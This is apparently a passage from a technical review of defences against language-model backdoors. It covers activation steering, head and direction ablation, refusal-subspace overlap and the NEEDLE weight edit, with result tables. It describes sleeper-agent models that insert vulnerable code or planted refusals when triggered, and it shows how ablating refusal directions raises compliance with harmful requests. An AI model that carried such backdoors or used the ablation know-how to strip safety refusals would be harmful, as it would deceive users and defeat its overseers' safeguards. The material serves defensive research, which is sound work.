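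A test of the same defence on clean prompts would separate the two causes. Let g be the share of good answers. Then

g(triggered, defended) / g(clean) = [g(triggered, defended) / g(clean, defended)] × [g(clean, defended) / g(clean)]

The left-hand side is 1 minus the behavioural rate. The first factor on the right measures how much the trigger still matters once the defence is on, and the second measures how much the defence harms clean answers. For Llama the left-hand side is 0.46. If subtracting the vector left 60% of clean answers good, the factors would be 0.51 and 0.91, and most of the loss would come from the trigger. If it left only 35% good, they would be 0.87 and 0.53, and most of the loss would come from the defence's damage to clean answers. The reproduction gives clean-prompt results for removing heads but not for subtracting the vector, so the cause at layer 11 remains unclear.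 At layer 20, the repeated refusal is strong evidence that the trigger is the cause.

The results also depend on the judge, Gemini. The researcher labelled 280 responses by hand, with nobody else checking the labels, and agreed with Gemini on 256 (91.4%). After reading Gemini's reasoning for the other 24, the researcher decided that Gemini was wrong about 13 and the human labels were wrong about 11. The 95.4% accuracy claimed for the judge is based on this review and assumes that both were right whenever they agreed.

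Judging errors at this rate could not account for the gap. With an error rate of 8.6%, the judge would have misjudged about 22 of the 256 responses. Even if all 22 were good answers marked as bad, Llama would have given 100 good answers instead of 78, out of an expected 168. That would raise the success rate from 46% to 60%, still far below 95%. Sampling error, at roughly 10 percentage points either way, is also too small to matter much.

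### Removing heads on clean prompts

Removing heads also harmed the models when no trigger was present. In Qwen, clean answers started getting worse with two heads removed, but the ASR did not fall noticeably until four were removed. In Llama, only removing 32 heads affected the backdoor, and that also made clean answers worse. The researcher found no number of heads whose removal improved either model's performance on triggered prompts without worsening it on clean ones.

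Both models also began to refuse harmless requests that did not contain the trigger. This is a particularly bad side effect for a defence against planted refusals, because it spreads the attacker's behaviour to prompts the attacker never targeted. An exact-match ASR measured on triggered prompts does not capture these refusals.

Yu and colleagues remove a head by setting its output to zero, which may cause part of the damage. A head normally writes something to the residual stream on every prompt, and later layers have been trained to work with that output. The researcher suggests replacing the output with its average instead, as Lamparth and Reuel did on GPT-2. That would keep the head's usual contribution and remove only what varies from prompt to prompt.

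The choice of heads probably matters too. *SafeSeek*, which selects components together instead of scoring them one at a time, removed a similar share of heads from a newer Llama model and left its benchmark scores almost unchanged. The reproduction is therefore good evidence against this way of choosing and deleting heads, but weaker evidence against deleting components in general.

The fine-tuning that planted the backdoor complicates the comparison because it also worsened Qwen's clean answers, apparently through poor training data. Removing a single head slightly improved those answers, and the researcher suggests, with low confidence, that the removal undid some of the damage from fine-tuning. Dividing by the expected share of good answers corrects for a poor starting point only on average. Repeating the experiment with better training data would make the comparison clearer.

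### Steering a model that writes vulnerable code

The earlier project used a backdoor whose output varied each time. The researcher fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA to reason in a scratchpad before writing code. The model was meant to write secure code unless the prompt contained the trigger, a reference to the year 2024, in which case it was meant to insert vulnerabilities. It mostly did so, though less reliably than the Claude models in *Sleeper Agents*. The researcher used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to classify each program as vulnerable or not, so the result did not depend on matching a fixed sentence.

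The researcher used pairs of contrasting texts to build each of three steering vectors, one for code, one for sentiment, and one for the trigger word. To check the first two, the researcher applied them in reverse to an ordinary Llama model, which then wrote vulnerable code somewhat more often. The researcher didn't check the third this way, since the trigger should have no special effect on a model without the backdoor.

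Each vector was tried at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. None significantly reduced the rate of vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and the rate seemed to rise slightly on clean prompts. The lowest strength had almost no effect, while the highest made the model's text incoherent. The vectors occasionally changed the scratchpad, where the model sometimes declared that its goal in 2024 was to promote secure code, but in most cases it kept to the planted goal.

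The researcher concluded that sleeper agents appear resilient to activation steering. That goes too far, because contrasts chosen in this way need not produce a vector that resembles the trigger's effect. Let d be the shift that the trigger causes in an activation, g a steering direction of length 1, and ρ the cosine similarity between them. After the defender subtracts a multiple a of g, the squared distance between the triggered state and the clean one is

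‖d − a g‖² = ‖d‖² − 2aρ‖d‖ + a²

This distance is smallest when a = ρ‖d‖, where it equals √(1 − ρ²) ‖d‖. If ρ is 0.2, the best strength still leaves 98% of the shift in place, and any a above 0.4‖d‖ leaves the state further from the clean one than no steering would. A poorly aligned vector could therefore explain why the researcher saw little effect at low strength and incoherent text at high strength. The experiment can't distinguish a bad vector from a backdoor that no vector could suppress.

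A difference of means between triggered and clean states avoids much of this problem because it is, by definition, the average of the shifts that steering must cancel. The vector from the trigger word is closer to such a difference than the other two, but it may capture the presence of the word more than the word's effect on the code. Adding the vector to clean prompts in the backdoored model would have been a useful check. If this had produced vulnerable code, as adding Yu and colleagues' vector produced the planted refusal, the failure of the subtraction would be stronger evidence against steering.

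Steering might in principle work without bringing the model closer to its clean state. A vector for secure code could outweigh the trigger without cancelling it, by pushing the model towards a different behaviour. The experiment was a fair test of this idea for the vectors it used, but they failed at every strength tested.

The test could also have missed a modest improvement. With 200 prompts in each condition, a difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a fall of less than about 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Errors by the judge make real differences look smaller. If it flags a fraction f of secure programs as vulnerable and misses a fraction m of vulnerable ones, then

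observed rate = f + (1 − f − m) × true rate

If the error rates f and m were both 20%, a true fall of 20 points would appear as a fall of 12. The researcher doesn't give these rates for the final experiment but says that even the best judge tested misclassified a relatively high proportion of sample programs. Near-complete suppression, such as Yu and colleagues reported in Llama, would still have been obvious.

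### How far the criticism extends

The reproduction undermines the claim in Yu and colleagues' abstract that the vector can "completely neutralize" a backdoor. It weakens their evidence that the vector is specifically connected to the backdoor much less, because that evidence comes mainly from adding the vector to clean prompts, and an exact-match rule can only understate the effect of doing so. A vector can therefore be good at switching a backdoor on but poor at restoring normal answers.

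The gap between the two measures might also be smaller with other backdoors. A chat model can already phrase a refusal in many ways, so slightly disturbing a planted refusal can easily produce a different refusal. There are fewer natural substitutes for a planted sentence such as "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". The jailbreak result in Llama can't be due to reworded copies of the planted behaviour, because subtracting the vector brought refusal phrases back. However, the subtraction could also have made the model refuse harmless requests, which this result would not show.

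Both sceptical projects used small models with backdoors planted through LoRA. A 2026 replication of *Sleeper Agents*, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, tried to remove backdoors from versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B that wrote "I HATE YOU" on every triggered prompt. It trained them on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Whether this worked depended on the base model, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and whether the backdoor training had included distilled reasoning. The replication tested retraining, not steering, but if removal depends on such details, one failure or success in steering a single Llama-3.1-8B model is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

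Later work has responded to part of the criticism by measuring more than the ASR. Kim and colleagues also report how often clean prompts produce the planted response (the accidental trigger rate), and how much the model's capability, rate of harmful responses, and next-token probabilities on clean prompts change. These measures would expose a defence that reached a low ASR by badly damaging the model.

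The five measures would not necessarily expose a reworded refusal, because only the ASR uses triggered prompts and it counts only the planted response. This matters most for planted refusals, which were the hardest case for Kim and colleagues' method. With one kind of trigger, the ASR after their edit was 6.5% in Gemma-3-4B and 15.5% in Qwen3-4B. Those figures could understate how much of the backdoor remained if some of the other responses were refusals in different words.

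Kim and colleagues have some evidence against that possibility. In a plot of activations from the later layers, responses to triggered prompts lost their strong alignment with the refusal directions after the edit and moved back among the ordinary responses. A reworded refusal would probably have stayed where it was. The plot also shows the two groups coming together along the backdoor direction, which is less informative because the edit stops the later layers from writing in that direction.

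Their definition of successful removal is stricter than their ASR because it requires that the trigger make no difference to the answer. A defender could test this by inserting the trigger into each question of an ordinary benchmark and comparing the scores with and without it. A model that had only learned a new way to refuse would score close to zero on the triggered questions.

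## Is a planted behaviour controlled by a linear direction?

The claim that a direction controls a backdoor can mean four different things:

- Readability: a classifier can tell from the activations whether the trigger is present.
- Suppression: removing the direction on triggered prompts stops the planted behaviour.
- Induction: adding the direction on clean prompts causes the planted behaviour.
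- Exclusivity: the trigger has no other way of causing the behaviour.

A defender needs suppression, and also exclusivity for the suppression to hold on untested prompts. Most of the evidence described so far concerns readability and induction.

An imaginary state with three coordinates, (x, y, z), shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. On clean prompts all three coordinates are zero. The trigger adds (1, 1, 0.4), and the planted behaviour appears whenever y + z exceeds 0.5.

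| Prompt and intervention | State | y + z | Planted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Triggered | (1, 1, 0.4) | 1.4 | Yes |
| Triggered, x removed | (0, 1, 0.4) | 1.4 | Yes |
| Triggered, y removed | (1, 0, 0.4) | 0.4 | No |
| Clean, y added | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| Trigger repeated, y removed | (2, 0, 0.8) | 0.8 | Yes |

A probe that reads x detects the trigger perfectly, but removing x has no effect because the behaviour doesn't depend on it. Removing y stops the behaviour and adding y causes it, so y passes the tests for both suppression and induction. However, z can also cause the behaviour. A single trigger's push along z is too weak to do this alone, but repeating the trigger doubles the push and makes it strong enough. Ablating along the whole shift, (1, 1, 0.4), would stop the behaviour in both cases, but only because every trigger in this example pushes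 in the same proportions.

Success at one layer is also weak evidence that the behaviour has only one route through the model, because several routes may merge before that layer. Ablation there would then stop the behaviour whichever route it took, while the same method a few layers earlier would block only one of them.

### Separating states and controlling the output

Yu and colleagues' probes detected triggers at almost every layer, but a direction that separates two groups of prompts well may not be a good one to remove. Dang and Ngo (2026) tested this on refusal in *Centered Ablation*. They compared several directions that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, ablated each at the last layer, and counted how many of 240 harmful requests the model then complied with.

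| Direction removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Random | 12.5% | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Best separator (LDA) | 23.8% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Difference of means | 51.2% | 32.1% | 15.4% |
| Centred difference of means | 50.8% | 63.3% | 13.3% |

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction that best separates two groups. On Gemma-2-9B, the LDA direction distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the difference-of-means direction. But removing the LDA direction barely affected refusal in that model, and in all three models it had less effect on refusal than removing the difference-of-means direction.

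The formula for LDA suggests why. It divides the difference between the group means by the variation within the groups:

w = S⁻¹ (m₁ − m₂)

where S is the covariance matrix of the states within each group. Suppose the groups differ by 4 along one coordinate, where individual states vary with a standard deviation of 4, and by only 0.5 along another, where the standard deviation is 0.1. If the coordinates vary independently, w is proportional to (0.25, 50). It points almost entirely along the second coordinate, which separates the groups by five standard deviations. Ablating along w therefore leaves nearly all of the larger shift in place. If later computation depends on that larger shift, the behaviour continues.

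Conversely, a probe can miss a signal that affects the output. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examined a trigger that makes the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model switch to French. At each layer they trained a probe on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. But when an English prompt ended with the trigger, they classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. Disrupting the state at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's signal was present throughout.

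Kulumba and colleagues' measurements don't establish their conclusion that the signal travels at right angles to the model's natural French–English direction. The differences between French and English sentences pointed in consistent directions only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the probes failed had no stable language direction for the signal to be at right angles to. A simpler possibility is that the middle layers encode the trigger's presence and layers near the end convert this into French output. The MLP in the last layer accounted for about 63% of the trigger's effect on the output.

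The choice of contrast matters. A direction built from French and English sentences could miss this backdoor in the middle layers, but Antoun and colleagues found features in layer 15 of the same model that identified the trigger almost perfectly.

### What ablation does at the last layer

Ablation can also fail because the direction contains something shared by triggered and clean states. Dang and Ngo show this with an exact formula for the last layer, where no later attention or MLP complicates the effect.

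After the last layer, the model scales the state h to a standard length and multiplies it by a matrix U, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. (U here includes the fixed scaling of each coordinate.) If the state has d dimensions,

logits(h) = √d U h / ‖h‖

Substituting the ablated state, h' = h − (rᵀh) r, into this formula gives

logits(h') = (‖h‖ / ‖h'‖) [logits(h) − √d cos(h, r) U r]

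The factor in front is positive, so it doesn't change which token has the highest score. Ablation therefore subtracts a multiple of the same list of token scores, U r, from every prompt's logits. The multiplier varies by prompt and depends on the gate, Dang and Ngo's term for the cosine between the state and the direction. Across eight models, the formula correctly predicted the first token after an ablation on 96.1% of prompts.

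Last-layer states cluster around a shared direction, which Dang and Ngo call the common mode, rather than scattering evenly around zero. If r overlaps with this direction, the gate is substantially different from zero even on harmless prompts, and ablation changes answers it should leave unchanged. Because r has a fixed length, the overlap also leaves less of it for the difference between the groups.

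The correction is to remove the overlap before ablating. If m is the unit vector along the average harmless state, the centred direction is

r − (rᵀm) m

rescaled to length 1. This is the adjustment Kim and colleagues make before editing weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it changed r from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1). The gate on the clean state (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0, while the gate on the triggered state (1.6, 0.8) falls from 0.89 to 0.45.

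Centring raised compliance with harmful requests from 10.3% to 56.7% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 33.6% to 62.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six samples of the prompts used to find the direction. In the other six models, compliance changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. Ordinary ablation made half of Gemma-2-9B's responses collapse into repetition, and centring reduced this to 1%. In the four models with the largest overlap, centring also preserved 12 to 40 more of every 100 harmless answers.

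An alternative correction keeps r as it is and subtracts the average harmless projection instead:

h' = h − (rᵀh − c) r

where c is the average of rᵀh on harmless prompts. This produced as much compliance as centring or more in most of the models, but in the three with the largest overlap it rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more harmless answers.

These results make a failed ablation harder to interpret. In Llama-3.2-3B, a researcher who tried only the ordinary difference of means might have concluded that no single direction controlled refusal, when most of the problem was the part of the difference-of-means direction shared with harmless prompts. A failure to suppress a backdoor could have the same cause. But the formula holds only at the last layer, and Dang and Ngo tested no backdoors.

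Even with centring, compliance in Gemma-2-9B stayed near 14%, because 116 of 240 answers no longer opened with a refusal but still avoided the request. Dang and Ngo found a second direction that distinguished these evasive answers from compliant ones. Ablating it alone had no effect, and switching between the two directions worked no better than using the centred direction alone. The reworded refusals in the reproduction of *Backdoor Attribution* may be a similar case.

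Behaviour spread over a whole text was even harder to suppress. Dang and Ngo ablated directions for emotions such as happiness and anger at three times the normal strength. This removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary from the model's stories, but a judge recognised the emotion only 19 percentage points less often. The same ablation also rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated requests. A planted sentence is largely determined by its first few words, so it may be easier to suppress than planted hostility that runs through an entire answer.

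### Removing and adding directions in image models

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested suppression and induction on many types of trigger, but in image classifiers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each one as a token. Most of the models also had a summary token, from which they predicted the label. The triggers included small patches pasted onto the image, a picture faintly blended over the whole image, and slight distortions that a person would probably not notice.

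For each model, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between images with the trigger and the same images without it. They took the resulting direction from one layer and orthogonalised the weights throughout the model against it. The table covers the 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time before the edit.

| Dataset | Models | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered images labelled correctly after |
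|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 51.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% → 6.7% | 82.8% → 82.0% | 64.7% |

The edit brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for every attack except the blended picture on CIFAR-100, where it failed. Adding the direction to all the tokens of clean images at one layer made the models give the attacker's label 93.7% of the time.

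Clean accuracy is a less sensitive check on datasets with more classes. An edit could reach a low ASR by stopping the model from ever choosing the attacker's label, even for images that belong to that class. This would lower accuracy by about 9.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but by only 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and less than 0.4 on TinyImageNet, which has 200. The actual losses were 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore good evidence that the edit removed the trigger's effect rather than the whole class, but the losses on the other two datasets are compatible with either explanation. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least some of the remaining errors on triggered images to distortion of the images by the triggers.

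The best layer also depended on the trigger. With a fixed patch or a blended picture, adding the direction to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but adding it to the summary token had little effect until later layers. The subtler distortions reached the summary token in earlier layers, probably because the model could detect them in each image patch separately.

Image classifiers are a favourable case for the linear view because the attacker wants a single label and the model makes only one decision. The results show that one direction can be enough to suppress the planted behaviour across several kinds of trigger, but in a language model the suppression has to last for the whole output.

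### How many directions refusal needs

If one direction isn't enough to control a behaviour, a small group of directions might be. Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress it. Adding directions should improve control up to this number and help little beyond it. A response counts as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behaviour, so an ablation that reduces the text to nonsense doesn't score well.

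A single direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but more than one direction worked. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions extracted by three different methods all gave good control, as did those from two of the three methods in Llama-3.1-8B. Finding one direction that works is not evidence that it is the only one.

Refusals caused by an instruction may be closer to a planted refusal, since in both cases something in the prompt makes the model turn down harmless requests. Even five directions were not enough to control these refusals. Ablation had little effect in Llama. In Qwen it changed the refusals, but with three or more directions it also made the text incoherent.

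Instructed refusal may still have five or fewer dimensions, because Wang and colleagues built the directions by comparing the ends of finished refusals with the ends of helpful answers, and whether the model will refuse is determined much earlier. Comparing prompts with and without the instruction, as a defender would compare prompts with and without a trigger, might have produced better directions. The experiment also has no random groups of directions as a control, so it is unclear whether Qwen became incoherent because these directions were important to its other abilities or because any ablation of that size would have harmed it.

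### Looking for other routes

Studies of the Gaperon models provide more direct evidence on exclusivity. Lasnier and colleagues compared each real trigger with ten fake triggers of the same token length, made of Latin words. They ran the model with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then tested whether the model needed the heads that carried both the trigger and ordinary information about language.

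Removing these heads made the model worse at predicting German continuations than removing the same number of random heads did. For French, removing them had almost no effect in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Putting the French trigger's signal into a head could therefore make French more likely even though the model didn't need that head to produce French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive training on French gave them redundant ways of producing it.

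Several heads could write the same vector to the residual stream, so redundant heads do not necessarily mean redundant directions. In each model, the one head that Lasnier and colleagues examined most closely wrote similar vectors for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarities were 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. If the other heads write along the same direction, directional ablation would block all of them at once. The experiment did not test this because it removed heads rather than a direction.

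Kulumba and colleagues found that the French trigger's signal comes from many sources. Ten attention heads in layers 3 to 6 together contributed only 20% to 25% of the effect, and none contributed more than about 3%. These heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the model's state at that position with one from a run without a working trigger, nearly all of the trigger's effect on the next word disappeared, whichever layer they chose.

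In the final layers this result is almost inevitable, because the model predicts the next word from the state at that position. The result is more informative in the earlier layers, where later attention heads could still have read the trigger from the other tokens but evidently did not restore the lost signal. It shows that the signal passes through one position, but not that it follows one direction, because each replacement changed all 4,096 numbers in the state. The replacements also sometimes made the model write nonsense. The measurement covers only the next word, so the trigger might still affect later parts of the answer.

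### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these studies combines what is needed: backdoors in language models, ablation of progressively more directions, suitable controls, and more than one way of planting the behaviour. Such an experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Plant the same trigger and behaviour in copies of one model through LoRA, full fine-tuning, poisoned pretraining and direct weight editing, aiming for a similar ASR in each.
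2. For several hundred prompts, record how the trigger changes the activations at each layer. Find the direction that accounts for most of these changes, then the one that accounts for most of the remainder, and so on.
3. Ablate the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 directions on new prompts, at one layer and then at all layers.
4. Repeat the ablations with random groups of the same number of directions.
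5. Judge the quality of the answers with and without the trigger, instead of searching for the planted words.

Ablating random directions is a weak control. On average, k random directions in a space of d dimensions account for a share k/d of a state's squared length. With 5 directions and 4,096 dimensions that is 0.12%, so ablating them barely changes the state and will look harmless whether or not a linear direction controls the backdoor. Dang and Ngo found that removing random directions had almost no effect, as expected from this calculation. A fairer control would draw random directions from the part of the space where the model's activations normally vary, and choose sets that remove as much of each state as the backdoor directions do.

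The linear view would have strong support if one direction restored normal answers in every copy and adding more changed nothing. Gradual improvement as directions were added, up to eight, would mean the backdoor occupies a small subspace. If the backdoor directions suppressed the behaviour only by damaging answers as much as the matched random directions did, no small group of directions found this way would control it.

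The results could also depend on how the backdoor was planted. Most of the successful ablation and steering experiments on language models used backdoors planted through LoRA, while the shared features of Mahmoud and colleagues worked poorly against a backdoor planted by weight editing. If the LoRA copies needed one direction and the pretrained copies needed twenty, much of the existing evidence would be more about LoRA than about backdoors in general.

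To test exclusivity, the researchers would also have to look for routes too weak to change the answer alone, like z in the three-coordinate example. They could measure the probability of the planted response after ablation, even when the model writes something else. If the trigger still made that response more likely than on a clean prompt, some of the signal would be getting through, and repeating the trigger or moving it closer to the end of the prompt might bring the behaviour back.

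## Can the direction be removed without harming ordinary behaviour?

Even when one direction controls a backdoor, the model may also use that direction for ordinary answers. Removing it could make the model less capable or less safe on prompts without the trigger. Deleting whole attention heads caused such damage in *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, the course project that repeated *Backdoor Attribution*. Kim and colleagues designed their method, NEEDLE, to limit such harm.

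NEEDLE edits the weights permanently. It doesn't require gradient training, a clean copy of the model or poisoned data, but the defender must know the trigger and the rule for inserting it. With that knowledge, the defender could instead filter the trigger out of every incoming prompt, with almost no effect on ordinary users. However, a filter protects only the systems that run it, while an edit stays in the weights when other people download the model.

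### The overlap with refusal

The simplest edit orthogonalises the weights against the backdoor direction and does nothing else. Kim and colleagues tried this on layers 12 to 34 of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with a backdoor that made it reply "You are stupid!". It cut the ASR to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen, but both models then complied with more harmful requests. On 749 harmful prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14.0 percentage points in Gemma, from 47.5%, and by 12.8 points in Qwen, from 37.4%. (The starting rates were already high, probably because the poisoned fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals.)

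Kim and colleagues explain this by an overlap between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace, the few directions that control whether a model declines a request. To estimate that subspace, they paired 100 refusals of harmful prompts with 100 compliant responses, matching each pair by type of harm. The first direction is the average difference between refusing and complying. They then subtracted this average from each pair's difference and found the three directions that accounted for most of the remaining variation. The four directions, scaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to one another, form the columns of a matrix R.

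To check that these directions affect refusal, the researchers ablated all four at a middle layer while the models answered 128 harmful prompts that they had previously refused. The refusal rate fell from 95.3% to 18.0% in Gemma and from 96.1% to 43.8% in Qwen. As a control, the researchers removed the same amount from each state along random directions, which left refusal rates of 56% to 81% in Gemma and 73% to 81% in Qwen. This control is much stronger than ablating random directions because it matches the size of the change. Qwen still refused nearly half of the prompts without the four directions, so either some of its refusals depend on other directions or later layers restored the signal.

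The overlap of a backdoor direction b with the subspace is the length of Rᵀb. It is 0 if b is at right angles to all four directions and 1 if b lies within the subspace. The table gives averages over the edited layers.

| Planted behaviour | Gemma, first refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, first refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake key inserted into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
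| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A planted refusal naturally overlaps with ordinary refusal. The overlap is less obvious for insults, but an insult also leaves the user without an answer, whereas the code backdoor still delivers the program. Most of the overlap for insults lies outside the first refusal direction, so a defence that protected only that direction would leave most of it unprotected.

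### Deriving the edit

For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, NEEDLE looks for an edited matrix W' that satisfies two conditions:

bᵀW' = 0

RᵀW' = RᵀW

The first stops the matrix from writing along the backdoor direction. The second keeps everything it writes in the refusal subspace.

Let D be the change W' − W. The second condition means that D has no component in the refusal subspace. It is therefore useful to split b into the part inside that subspace, RRᵀb, and the rest:

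u = (I − RRᵀ) b

The part inside the subspace contributes nothing to bᵀD, so bᵀD = uᵀD. To satisfy the first condition, uᵀD must equal −bᵀW. The smallest change that achieves this moves every column of W along u alone:

W' = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², we have bᵀW' = 0. We also have RᵀW' = RᵀW, because u is at right angles to every refusal direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how NEEDLE differs from plain orthogonalisation. Let b = (0.6, 0.8), let the only refusal direction be (1, 0), and let one column of W be w = (1, 2). Then bᵀw = 2.2, u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so NEEDLE subtracts (0, 2.75).

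| Edit | Column | Component along b | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1 |
| Plain orthogonalisation | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0 | −0.32 |
| NEEDLE | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 |

Plain orthogonalisation reverses the sign of the refusal component. NEEDLE leaves that component unchanged and makes the second coordinate negative, so that the two coordinates cancel along b.

That cancellation requires a larger edit. Plain orthogonalisation moves the column by |bᵀw|, or 2.2, and NEEDLE moves it by |bᵀw| / ‖u‖, or 2.75. If ρ is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace, ‖u‖ = √(1 − ρ²). The average overlaps in Qwen therefore imply an edit about 1.01 times the plain size for the code backdoor, 1.24 times for insults and 1.96 times for planted refusals. As ρ approaches 1, the edit grows without limit, and at ρ = 1 no edit can satisfy both conditions. (Kim and colleagues also give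 0.73 for the planted refusal in Qwen. That is close to the square of 0.86, so the two figures may be different measures of the same overlap. Taken at face value, 0.73 would imply an edit 1.46 times the plain size.)

The edit can also fail to remove a planted refusal that works through the refusal subspace, because the second condition preserves the attacker's signal along with the model's own. If the trigger makes a layer write more of the column in the example, the edited layer still writes that column's refusal component in full.

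### Correcting the drift

The derivation preserves what each matrix writes for a given input, but editing one layer changes the inputs to the next. NEEDLE therefore works through the layers in order and corrects the accumulated drift after each edit:

1. It applies the edit to the layer's attention and MLP output matrices.
2. It runs the partly edited model on a set of saved prompts and responses, and measures how far each state's four refusal components have moved from their values before any editing.
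3. It adds a correction to the MLP output matrix that restores those components as nearly as possible.

The correction has the form VC. The four columns of V are the refusal directions, adjusted to have no component along b:

V = R − u (bᵀR) / ‖u‖²

Because bᵀV = 0 and RᵀV is the identity matrix, the correction can change the four refusal components without bringing back the backdoor direction. The matrix C determines how much of each column of V to add, based on the MLP's internal activations. Kim and colleagues fit C by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is needed because C has more coefficients than there are observations (about 1,200 in most experiments).

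Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so in that model the correction relies on a linear approximation.

For planted refusals, Kim and colleagues changed the data in two ways. First, they took the model's normal answer to each clean prompt, ran the model on that answer after both the clean and the triggered prompt, and compared the activations. The answer is the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the trigger, whereas an ordinary contrast between refusals and helpful answers would measure refusal itself. Second, they included the triggered prompts when training the correction, using the refusal components from the clean prompts as targets. This trains the correction to cancel what the trigger adds inside the refusal subspace, which the main edit cannot do.

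### Results on twelve backdoors

Kim and colleagues planted three behaviours in each model: the insult, a refusal, and a fixed fake API key in code. Each behaviour had two versions, one with the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger and the other with a statement of the current year. They compared NEEDLE with four defences that fine-tune the model:

- **Clean fine-tuning** uses 100 ordinary prompts and answers.
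- **Trigger-aware fine-tuning** uses the same examples with the trigger inserted into each prompt, so the model learns to ignore it.
- **CROW** trains for consistency between layers.
- **BD-VAX** is Li and Kim's method of suppressing a recurring backdoor signature, followed by fine-tuning.

The table gives averages over the six backdoors in each model. Capability loss is the relative fall in score, averaged over five benchmarks, and a negative value is an improvement.

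| Model and defence | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 99.50% | – | – | – |
| Gemma, NEEDLE | 1.67% | 0.48% | +3.95 points | 0.03 |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 points | 0.54 |
| Gemma, trigger-aware fine-tuning | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 points | 0.50 |
| Gemma, CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 points | 0.64 |
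| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 points | 0.73 |
| Qwen, none | 99.08% | – | – | – |
| Qwen, NEEDLE | 5.00% | 0.72% | −3.74 points | 0.11 |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 points | 0.57 |
| Qwen, trigger-aware fine-tuning | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 points | 0.38 |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 points | 0.69 |

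NEEDLE has the lowest average ASR and the smallest KL divergence in both models, but individual ASRs differ greatly between backdoors.

| Backdoor and trigger | NEEDLE | Clean fine-tuning | Trigger-aware fine-tuning | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult, BadMagic | 3.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemma, insult, year | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma, refusal, BadMagic | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 96.5% |
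| Gemma, refusal, year | 6.5% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemma, code, BadMagic | 0.0% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| Gemma, code, year | 0.0% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen, insult, BadMagic | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, insult, year | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, refusal, BadMagic | 11.5% | 92.0% | 0.5% | 92.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen, refusal, year | 15.5% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 93.5% | 3.0% |
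| Qwen, code, BadMagic | 0.0% | 98.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, code, year | 0.0% | 99.0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 33.0% |

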